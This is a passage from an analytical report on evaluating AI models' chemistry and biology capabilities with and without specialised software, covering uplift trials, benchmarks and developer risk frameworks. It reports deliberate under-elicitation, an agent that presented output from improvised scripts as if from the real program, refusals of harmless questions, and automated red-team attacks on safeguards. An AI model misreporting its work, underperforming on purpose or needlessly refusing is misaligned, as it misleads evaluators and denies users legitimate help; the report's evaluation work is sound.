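A standard search is harder to verify than a standard configuration. Anyone can check whether a developer used the required prompt, but it is difficult to check whether its staff tried hard to find a better one. METR pointed out that a developer who wants a low score can get one without tampering with the model or knowing the questions. A model trained as a chat assistant will do badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone prepares it for them, so the developer only has to prepare it poorly.

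Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They also think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, so such a rule would sometimes reveal assumptions that nobody knows how to justify adequately.

The international guide recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why. Transcripts of the runs can reveal problems that the score alone does not show. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes practice at AISI, lists software bugs and under-elicitation among the limitations of pass rates.

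A more direct check is to have another team try to beat the result. METR suggested this in 2024, and considered a month of unsuccessful effort by a developer's team moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a lot of work. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and METR expected that general progress in agents could later make the same gains much easier.

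## Separating the model's contribution from the tool's

A good protocol shows what a model and its software tools can do together, but not how much of the score comes from the model. On some chemistry tasks, the tools do just as well without a language model. In those cases, whether the agent makes anyone more dangerous depends on who could already run the tools.

### What the software scores alone

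Yu and colleagues' appendix to *ChemToolAgent* also lists scores for leading specialised programs that use no language model. The table gives the percentage of questions that these programs and the two agents answered correctly, using the same 50 questions per task.

| Task | Software alone | GPT-4o agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Retrosynthesis | 42 | 42 | 42 |
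| Passage from blood to brain (yes or no) | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Systematic name from SMILES | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Toxicity (yes or no) | 90 | 82 | 58 |

The software matched the GPT-4o agent exactly on reaction prediction and retrosynthesis, but it wasn't the same software that the agent used. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) chose the comparison programs in *LlaSMol*, the paper that introduced the test questions. For reaction prediction, they trained RSMILES, while the agent called an IBM service that runs Molecular Transformer. For retrosynthesis, they and the agent used separately trained copies of Molecular Transformer. With only 50 questions, the standard errors are 6 to 7 points, so the exact match is partly luck.

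The error review described earlier is better evidence that the tools determined the agent's score. All but one of the GPT-4o agent's errors on the specialised tasks came from the tools. GPT-4o almost never turned a correct tool output into a wrong answer, so the tools alone could have scored only slightly higher, if at all. They might have scored lower if the model sometimes corrected their errors.

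Another quick check is to change the model. If the score barely changes, it probably depends on the tools. On reaction prediction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by five questions out of 50 without tools, but by only one with them. In Crucible Bench, the best agent scored 80% higher than the worst with the same tools, so the model clearly mattered.

An agent can also beat the comparison software without the model contributing much. Both agents did this on molecule naming, where they each answered eight more of the 50 questions correctly than the software did. Their naming tool can look up a molecule in PubChem, the database that supplied the test names, while the comparison software has to work out the name.

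On toxicity, the Claude agent scored 32 points below the software, a gap of almost four standard errors by Miller's formula. The agent had a predictor of the same design, so it probably overrode some of the predictor's answers, as the GPT-4o agent did on the question about paricalcitol. The software was trained on examples from the dataset, so it was fitted to what that dataset counts as toxic. A model that takes the question literally can score lower even if its chemistry is just as good.

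### Four conditions instead of two

Most of the comparisons so far keep the model fixed and add tools. To separate the contributions, an evaluator also has to keep the tools fixed and remove the model, which gives four conditions:

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | *N* | *T* |
| **Model** | *M* | *B* |

Three quantities follow from the four scores:

- The model's effect with tools present is *B* − *T*.
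- The tools' effect with the model present is *B* − *M*.
- The interaction is *B* − *M* − *T* + *N*. It measures how much more the model adds when the tools are there than when they aren't.

For GPT-4o on reaction prediction, *M* is 12 and *B* is 78. If a script passes each question straight to the software, *T* is about 78. With neither model nor software there is no answer, so *N* is 0. The tools' effect is 66 points, the model's effect with tools present is about zero, and the interaction is −12. The interaction is negative because the few correct predictions GPT-4o could make alone add nothing to the score once the predictor is available.

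But a script already specifies which program to run and how to format the input, and a person may not know either. To measure uplift, the "no model" row should therefore describe a particular kind of user. The next table compares an expert who can already run the software with a novice who can't. The novice's 12 and the three scores of 78 come from the GPT-4o results, and the other scores are invented for illustration.

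| User | Neither | Model only | Tools only | Both | Model's effect with tools | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 25 | 78 | 78 | 0 | −5 |
| Novice | 0 | 12 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 66 |

The agent's score is the same in both rows, but the model adds 78 points for the novice and nothing for the expert. The novice would get that gain only if they could get the agent running, ask it the right question and use the answer. Somebody who can't do the laboratory work may gain little from a correct prediction.

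Which difference matters also depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model when the chemistry software is already public needs *B* − *T*. Someone deciding whether to publish a new chemistry program that existing agents could run needs *B* − *M*. The large gains from tools in *ChemToolAgent* and Crucible Bench are *B* − *M* differences, so they don't show how much the model would help a person who already has the software.

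There is no single correct way to divide the novice's 78 points between the model and the software. The model alone adds 12 points, the software alone adds none, and the other 66 appear only when the novice has both. Splitting those 66 evenly would credit the model with 45 points and the software with 33, but the even split is a convention, and neither of the two release decisions requires it.

The "model only" score also depends on how hard the evaluators tried to raise it. Yu and colleagues tested a small Mistral model that they had fine-tuned on chemistry tasks in the *LlaSMol* work. Without tools, it scored 56% on reaction prediction and 26% on retrosynthesis, compared with 12% and 0% for GPT-4o. If an agent built on that model also scored 78% on reaction prediction, the tools would appear to add 22 points instead of 66, because fine-tuning had already taught the model much of what the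 software does.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine four noisy scores instead of two. If the scores have independent errors, each with standard error σ, the interaction has a standard error of 2σ, compared with about 1.4σ for a simple difference. On a 50-question test with about half the answers right, the interaction's standard error is 14 points. The novice's interaction of 66 points would be well outside that noise, but the expert's −5 would be indistinguishable from zero.

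*T* is easy to measure for software alone, since a short script can send the test questions to the program. Measuring it for people requires an experiment, which many studies skip, and they test only whether an agent can operate the software.

### Whether agents can operate specialised software

The most detailed recent test of this kind concerns biology. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They argue that biological design software usually requires expertise, which keeps non-experts from misusing it, and that a capable agent could remove this barrier.

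The first part of the study tested whether agents could choose the right program. It had 61 questions, each asked once with 53 options and once with none, and the agents could search the web. Thirty-two questions named a function, such as designing a protein, and six of the seven models scored above 80% on these in the multiple-choice format. The other 29 described a design goal with some potential for harm. All the models did worse on those, partly because several refused or a content filter stopped them. Models that answered nearly everything also did worse, but the two sets covered different problems, so the second may have been harder.

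In the second part, agents had to operate two programs from their published code. One predicts how changes to a viral protein affect recognition by the immune system, and the other designs proteins. With the prediction program, the agent had to reproduce a calculation from a published study, and a run succeeded only if the final number was correct to within 0.01. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of the task.

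To measure the agent's skill separately from the quality of the software, Lee and colleagues scored the protein-design task on whether the agent carried out the steps properly, not on whether the resulting protein would work. Scored this way, the GPT-4o agent in the chemistry study would have come close to full marks on retrosynthesis, although only 42% of its answers matched the record. This score measures whether an agent can take over running the software but not whether the output is useful, so an evaluator also needs the ordinary score.

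Models that attempted the prediction task generally completed it, though not every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in an otherwise sensible run. Lee and colleagues think a person who asked follow-up questions could have caught many of these mistakes, even without knowing the software, but they didn't test this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which they expected to be among the strongest, refused or were blocked by filters so often that their ability is largely unmeasured.

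The study also varied the prompt to imitate users with more or less knowledge of biology, but extra detail didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added details had little to do with the agents' mistakes. A more worrying reading is that the agents already supplied the knowledge a novice would lack. Since no people took part, the study can't show how novices would have done with or without an agent. In terms of the four conditions, it measured something close to *B* and assumed that *T* is low.

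An earlier benchmark, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* from 2025, had a similar design and a similar problem with refusals. It tested six models on a protein-design workflow: retrieving a structure, generating variants with one program and checking them with another. Three models refused every task. The others could find information, identify suitable tools and sometimes run them, but they were inconsistent at planning and at navigating the software environment. RAND's 2026 agents seem more dependable, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

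Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole workflow. Some people can run one program through a web page but couldn't connect five, so their "tools only" score would fall as the workflow grew longer, and the model's effect could rise even if none of the programs improved.

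### What an uplift trial measures

An uplift trial directly measures a model's effect on people. Researchers randomly assign participants to two or more arms, so that the groups differ only by chance, and give one arm the model. The comparison arm gets whatever people would otherwise have used. The difference in results is the uplift. It depends as much on the comparison arm as on the model, because almost any model looks helpful when compared with a person who has nothing.

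*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Together, the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given goals but had to work out the methods themselves.

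The comparison arm could use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos, but filters blocked language models. The other arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models had their safety classifiers switched off, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND study. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

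The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the model arm and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet arm. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

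Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

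The transcripts suggest why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over to participants' results. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on the DNA-assembly task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a novice is unlikely to notice such errors. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those who used the models more didn't do better on the cell-growing task.

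Specialised software might prevent wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems, trained on biological data, that make far fewer such errors, and they warn against using their own results to estimate what models can do with added scaffolds and tools. Neither arm received an agent connected to specialised software, so the trial mainly compares *M* with *N* and doesn't show whether novices would have gained more from a model that could run such software for them.

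Adding the missing arms would have left far too few successes in each arm to estimate an interaction. With four arms of about 38 people and a success rate of 6%, each arm would have produced two or three successes.

### The argument for testing people, and the price

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift trials should become standard practice. It points out that developers already define the danger in terms of uplift. OpenAI, for instance, tracks whether its models provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. A benchmark can't measure that assistance because it tests the model without a person. Experts who rate a model's answers don't try to act on them. Red-teaming usually stops once the model has produced something harmful, and the reports rarely cover what a determined person could have found with a search engine.

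One recommended design has at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The uplift ratio *U* is the score of people with the AI divided by the score of people without it. *S* is the score of people with the AI divided by the higher of the other two scores. If *S* is above 1, people with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone.

For the invented novice with the tool-equipped agent, *S* is 78/78, or 1, so the novice adds nothing beyond passing on the agent's answer. *U* is 78/0, which is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. But *U* is also infinite if one novice in a hundred succeeds with the model and none succeed without it, so the difference in success rates should appear next to the ratio.

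The phrase "ordinary resources" doesn't specify whether the comparison arm gets specialised software. For the expert in the earlier example, *U* is either 1 or almost 4, depending on the answer. However, Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to specify the scaffold and tools in advance and to vary them where possible.

They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By a rough calculation, that takes 50 to 60 people per arm at the base rate in Hong and colleagues' trial. The trial had 76 per arm, so it was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, though too small to detect a doubling. Its confidence interval excludes a fivefold increase. Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, which can't be determined statistically.

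The obvious objection to such trials is their cost. The biology trial needed a staffed laboratory for eight weeks and paid its participants by the hour. Even a trial this expensive relies on proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on the task of concern. In their worked example, the lowest correlation they would accept is 0.25, at which uplift on the proxy explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

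Delay may be the more serious problem. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the results came out in February 2026. By June, RAND was publishing tests of GPT-5.5. The finding of little uplift applies to models that developers had already replaced, used by people with four hours of training on them.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full trials can't keep up with new releases. They suggest fitting a regression that predicts *U* from a model's benchmark scores, and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. There is still very little data for such a regression. Their review of public studies contains nine values of *U*, from five evaluations with different tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1 on drafting a plan to acquire biological weapons, while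 a later card gave 1.5 for the same model and task. With that much variation between studies, a forecast could easily be too imprecise to distinguish two successive models.

Trials of computer-based skills would be much easier to run. A participant can predict the products of dozens of harmless reactions in an afternoon, and the questions can be chosen so that success is not rare. Such a trial could test novices and experts in all four conditions (with or without software, and with or without an agent) within weeks. It would cover only the computational part of the work, but that is where chemistry software and agents can most directly replace expertise.

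## How hazardous-chemistry evaluations treat tools today

Almost no public evaluation of hazardous chemistry gives the model chemistry software. Question banks test bare models, and refusal tests measure a model's willingness to answer more than its ability. OpenAI and Anthropic give their models tools, but most of the tests they describe concern biology. Crucible Bench supplies dozens of chemistry tools, but for ordinary research tasks.

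### From a tool demonstration to question banks

In the best-known early example, described in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a red teamer connected the model to search and chemistry software. The combined system could look for alternatives to a given compound, a multistep task that depends on database access. The published demonstration used a cancer drug.

This was a demonstration rather than a measurement, with no score, no bare-model arm and no count of failed runs. It still showed that the combination could work, and ChemCrow's results on 14 tasks later that year also suggested that it could.

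Later standardised tests mostly left out tools. WMDP, released in 2024, includes 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models normally answer without tools. The commonly cited scores on these questions are 43.3% for human experts and about 79% for models from mid-2025. We found no primary source for either figure, so they are only a rough guide.

Guessing inflates the experts' score. Each question has four options, so someone who knows nothing scores 25% on average. If people and models guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 43.3% corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers, and 79% to knowing about 72%.

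Even so, the gap is weak evidence about who could plan or carry out a synthesis. Chemists specialise, so a model that has read much of the literature will beat any one of them on facts from across the field. But those chemists can also notice that a reaction has gone wrong and change the procedure, which the questions don't test. A high score can't show that a model is dangerous, because recognising the right option is much easier than doing the work. A low score could once have helped to show that a model wasn't dangerous, since a model that lacked the basic facts would probably fail at the rest, but current models know too many of the facts to score low.

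The UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) reported a similar result in May 2024. Several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on a set of more than 600 expert-written questions covering both chemistry and biology. We found no chemistry result from the institute that compares a model with and without chemistry software.

For tests like these, leaving out the tools may not matter much. In 2024, chemistry software didn't raise GPT-4o's exam scores, and retrieval barely changed them. But tools raised its score on reaction prediction by 66 points. Testing without tools looks adequate for these question banks largely because they contain few tasks like reaction prediction, where it would fail.

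### FUSE: knowledge, resistance and usable answers

*FUSE* (September 2026) goes beyond multiple-choice questions and centres on a user with general scientific literacy, access to a commercial model and no laboratory. It measures the model's knowledge, whether its defences hold against persistent requests, and how usable its answers are when it complies. It tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families.

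The knowledge part has 3,773 multiple-choice questions, 1,835 of them on chemistry. Chemistry scores ranged from 44.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79.5% for GPT-5.5. Most questions cover ordinary science, including some from Chinese college entrance exams. Only 304 concern hazards specifically, and 265 of those are chemistry questions. On these 304, the models scored 3.8 points lower on average, and their ranking hardly changed.

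For the second part, an automated red-team agent held five-round conversations with each model, 142 of them about chemistry. GPT-4o-mini then scored how well each model resisted. The third part has 200 open-ended questions, half on chemistry, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for completeness and practical usefulness.

Three experts graded 50 of the answers in the third part, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge's scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Nobody tested the chemistry in a laboratory, so a high score means only that GPT-4o-mini rated the answer as usable.

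*FUSE* tested all 12 models through their normal commercial interfaces with safeguards on, which greatly affected some results. Claude Opus 4.8 returned an empty reply in 78.6% of conversation turns, apparently because a filter outside the model had removed the text. *FUSE* counted each empty reply as a successful refusal, giving the model 99.6 out of 100 for resistance. Scoring conversations with only empty replies as zero would have lowered this to 23.7. Neither number measures what the model would do without the filter. The model scored 98.5 in conversations with no empty replies, but those may have been the easier ones.

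The *FUSE* framework has a mode that gives models a command line, Python, file access and web search, but it used this mode only in a pilot on cyberattacks, with three older models and 16 scenarios. The chemistry and biology tests had no tools, even though the person *FUSE* describes could download free chemistry software or ask an agent to install it. *FUSE* deliberately excludes long autonomous work, so its chemistry results apply to chatbots, not agents.

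### onepot-Bench 0: easy calculations and hard predictions

*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), from a company with its own automated laboratory, provides the clearest evidence that answering chemistry questions and doing chemistry work are different skills. It tested up to 13 models on three kinds of task, all without tools and with default settings.

The first is a set of 800 questions about properties of single molecules, such as molecular weight or number of rings, with each molecule written as SMILES. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 48.8%. Wang and colleagues calculated most of the reference answers with RDKit, a free chemistry library. An agent that could run RDKit should get nearly everything right, so tools could add at most about four points to Opus 5's score and about 50 to Haiku 4.5's.

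Safeguards, rather than poor chemistry, lowered Claude Fable 5's score by about nine points at high reasoning effort. The model refused 38 of these harmless questions at low effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high, and most of them concerned large biological molecules. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5 scored 87.5% at high effort. When Opus 5 answered the refused questions instead, the combined score was 96.4%, the best in the test.

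#### The refusal test

The second task measures propensity by prompting models to explain how to make each of 282 substances. Fifty are benign, and the rest range from substances banned in sport to chemical weapons. The table gives results for six of the 11 models at high reasoning effort. A "partial disclosure" is a reply that reveals something relevant before it ends in a refusal or a filter cuts it off.

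| Model | Refused, controlled substances (%) | Refused, benign substances (%) | Partial disclosures, controlled substances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100 | 96 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 39 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 0 | 5 |

The refusal rates leave out partial disclosures, so they make some models look more cautious than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol's 63% refusal rate covers only replies that were either clean refusals or full answers. Of all the replies in which the model identified the substance, about half were clean refusals, 22% were partial disclosures, and the remaining 29% or so were full answers.

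Muse Spark also refused nearly all harmless requests, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is well behaved. Wang and colleagues therefore combine two rates into an index, √(*c* × *q*), where *c* is the share of benign requests the model answers and *q* is the share of controlled ones it refuses. Muse Spark scored about 23% on this index and GPT-5.5 about 85%. The ranking changed on a second set of 201 designer drugs, so the index still depends on which substances are tested.

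None of these figures measures whether the answers would have worked, so a model that confidently describes an impossible synthesis counts the same as one that gives a correct procedure.

#### The laboratory test

In the third task, models had to predict whether real reactions had succeeded. The company had run 80 reactions in each of eight common classes, half of them successful, and had not published the results. The models received the starting materials, the target and the conditions, then answered yes or no.

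A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. Opus 5 did better in the remaining class. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help, and it made several models worse. Most models outside the Claude family overestimated how likely a reaction was to work, as the agents in Crucible Bench overestimated yields.

The comparison was uneven because Wang and colleagues had trained the statistical model on their own laboratory's data, which the language models had not seen. This limits what we can conclude about the language models' chemical knowledge. Still, anyone who wanted these predictions would do better with a basic program and the right data than with a bare model.

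It also shows what a bare test can miss, since the statistical model is itself a tool and an agent that could call it would presumably do about as well as it does. An outsider couldn't get this program, because it depends on private data. The better the available substitutes, the more the bare score understates an adversary's chances, but the benchmark doesn't test any substitutes.

Models also had to choose which of two catalysts had worked for each of 95 pairs of reactions. None did significantly better than chance. With so few pairs, that requires getting about 60% right, so the test could have missed a small ability.

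### OpenAI: a chemical classification based on biology tests

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, puts biological and chemical risks in one category. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated the model as "High" in this category. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and described the decision as precautionary.

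The card lists seven evaluations under "Biological and Chemical", all about biology. Chemistry experts took part in one, but it was about designing new biological threats. OpenAI explains that it prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because biological threats are potentially more severe.

Unlike the question banks, these tests did use tools. OpenAI often used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, and let it browse the web. Browsing had mixed effects:

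- On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent with browsing did better than any other model tested, though still below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models.
- On questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, browsing helped somewhat.

OpenAI also had to allow for answers that the model might simply find online, and for some tests it reported only runs without browsing.

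SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, found a similar pattern. The agent performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tasks that gained little from searching, and better on tasks that depended on it. On ten questions that required an extensive literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

SecureBio asked the agent to use a specialised protein-design program, but the agent couldn't install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts instead and presented their output as if it had come from the real program. This failure is some evidence of how the agent performs in its normal product, but little evidence of what it could do with the program already installed. An evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of the agent's capability has to provide working software.

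The product also changed during testing. On two sets of biology questions, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio used the ordinary ChatGPT interface, so it had no control over the scaffold.

The following month, OpenAI also treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in this category. For its later models, up to GPT-6 Astra, we found no published chemistry test that lists the tools the model had. The classification may well have been cautious enough for all of them, but we found no evidence of how much chemistry software would add to what any of these models can do.

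### Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic also groups chemical and biological weapons together, but uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so judgements from before and after that date may not be directly comparable.

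In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic based its assessment on Mythos, whose safeguards are more permissive, so refusals should have interfered less than in a test of Fable.

The second half of this judgement is a rule-out claim, which needs much more support than the warning in the first half. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin. It rested mostly on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

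The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences. The model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool calls and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the reviewers' assumed wages of $150 to $250 an hour. Under METR's 2024 protocol, the token budget should be worth at least twice the cost of paying a human, which here would mean 12 to 30 times as many tokens. The test may therefore have understated the model's ability. It is also a biology test, so even a bigger budget would not have measured the model's ability in chemistry.

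#### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic judges newer Opus models partly by comparing them with the Mythos line. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic found Opus 5 about as capable as a Mythos model that had not crossed the higher thresholds, so it concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed them either. The results thezvi discusses are from virology, where Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5.

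The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, gives similar reasoning. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. It says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The card's executive summary doesn't name a chemistry test or say which tools the model had. It reports that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but gives no such comparison for chemical weapons.

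This kind of comparison saves work and is reasonable when two models have similar strengths. But any gap in the evidence about the first model carries over to the second. If three experts were too few to judge how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons, its similarity to Opus 5.5 doesn't make the evidence about Opus 5.5 any stronger.

Outside testing hasn't filled the gap. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks, but their agreement covered only AI research and development. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

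#### An exercise with tools

The most recent and most relevant exercise so far involved Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams used the model in two scenarios with 16 participants each. One concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths (a group of metals). The rare-earth scenario sounds like a harmless proxy for chemistry, though the quoted passages don't describe the task.

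Fourteen of the 16 people in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 in the equivalent exercise with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' statements and the graders' estimates are also opinions about what would have happened without the model. Measuring that would require a comparison group with the same software but no model, and the passages don't mention one.

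The card also reports that teams had "significant operational issues", including some with tool use, that did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Many would probably count as spurious under METR's classification of failures. They matter for a CB-2 decision because a well-resourced adversary could fix them, and the low feasibility scores might partly reflect a poor set-up. However, Anthropic mainly blames the model's poor judgement. It found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature of little relevance, and better software wouldn't obviously fix either problem.

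### The protocols side by side

The table covers the main evaluations in order of date. "Not found" means that we found no public statement on the point.

| Evaluator and date | What the chemistry part tests | Tools | Safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (March 2023) | One demonstration with a cancer drug | Search and chemistry software | Pre-release model | Tools extended what the model could do |
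| WMDP-Chemistry (2024) | 408 multiple-choice questions | Normally none | Depends on who runs it | Models well above experts by mid-2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute (May 2024) | Expert-written questions, combined with biology | Not found | Not found | Several models near PhD level |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No separate chemistry test listed | Browsing and code, in biology tests | Often a helpful-only version | High, as a precaution |
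| Wang and colleagues (August 2026) | Molecular properties, refusals, reaction outcomes | None | On | Good at calculation, poor at predicting real reactions |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Feedback from three experts, according to outside reviewers | Not found for chemistry | More permissive version | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| *FUSE* (September 2026) | Knowledge, resistance to pressure, usable answers | None | On | Similar knowledge, very different resistance |
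| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Not in the card's summary | Not in the card's summary | Not in the card's summary | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Possibly the rare-earth scenario | Yes, with operational problems | Not found | Not CB-2 |

Since the GPT-4 demonstration, none of these evaluations is known to have given a model specialised chemistry software for a chemistry task, though the rare-earth teams may have had some. None reports testing a model both with and without tools on the same chemistry questions, as Yu and colleagues did for harmless chemistry in 2024.

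### Whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry

Critics of this practice say that "chem-bio" evaluations are mostly biology evaluations, built by biologists. Planning a synthesis, choosing conditions, fixing a failed reaction and producing larger amounts are separate skills that a biology test might miss. A list of questions about known toxic chemicals would miss them too, because the danger lies in what the model helps someone do.

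The usual reply is that biological threats are more severe, because a pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, while the harm from a chemical is limited by the amount somebody has made. OpenAI gives severity as its reason for concentrating on biology. It makes sense to examine the worst threat first when experts are limited and a model's release is a few weeks away.

That is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that biology scores predict chemistry scores. *FUSE* tested the same 12 models on both subjects, which allows a rough check. The rank correlation between biology and chemistry scores is 0.70 for knowledge and 0.89 for resistance to pressure, so models that do better in one subject usually do better in the other.

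Some models don't follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked eighth in biology knowledge and second in chemistry knowledge. Claude Opus 4 scored 97 for resistance in biology and 82 in chemistry, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67 in biology and 80 in chemistry. *FUSE* concludes that auditing one subject can't replace auditing the other. That seems right for a decision about a single model, even though the correlations are fairly high and 12 models is a small sample.

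Relying on biology tests to classify a model's chemistry risk is a bigger problem when the model falls below the threshold. The developer then clears it for chemistry too, possibly without having tested it there. Anthropic's claim that its models have not reached CB-2 carries this risk. If the biology tests instead put a model over the threshold, as with OpenAI's High classification, the developer treats it as dangerous in chemistry too and, at worst, adds safeguards that chemistry alone didn't require.

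Anthropic could answer that the weaknesses it found are general, so a model that misjudges novelty in biology will probably misjudge it in chemistry too. This is plausible for developing a new weapon, which takes much judgement, but less convincing for narrower steps that existing software already handles. For example, GPT-4o's agent did well on reaction prediction in 2024 just by passing each question to a program.

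Chemistry and biology can be tested separately, at least for safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes separate chemical and biological scores for 54 models, based on how often a single attempt at an attack gets past the safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates in November 2026 were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. Attacks on safeguards are easy to automate. Capability tests also need expert graders and suitable tasks, which is probably a large part of why chemistry gets less attention.

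Tools strengthen the case for testing chemistry and biology separately. A tool's benefit depends on whether it fits the task, so a biology test with web browsing can't measure what a reaction predictor or a synthesis planner would add in chemistry. Even if bare models' scores in the two subjects were perfectly correlated, their scores with tools might not be, because chemists and virologists have different software available.

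## What can falsify a tool-equipped run

Tools add new ways for a test to give the wrong result. Leaked answers and cheating usually inflate a model's score, while broken software, refusals and deliberate underperformance lower it. When a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, faults that lower the score are worse because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Correcting for leaks and cheating can have the same effect if evaluators mark every suspicious success as a failure.

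### Leaked answers

A bare model can repeat an answer from its training data, but an agent with web search can also find the answer during the test. As OpenAI points out in its system card for ChatGPT agent, a high score is then poor evidence that the model could have solved the problem itself.

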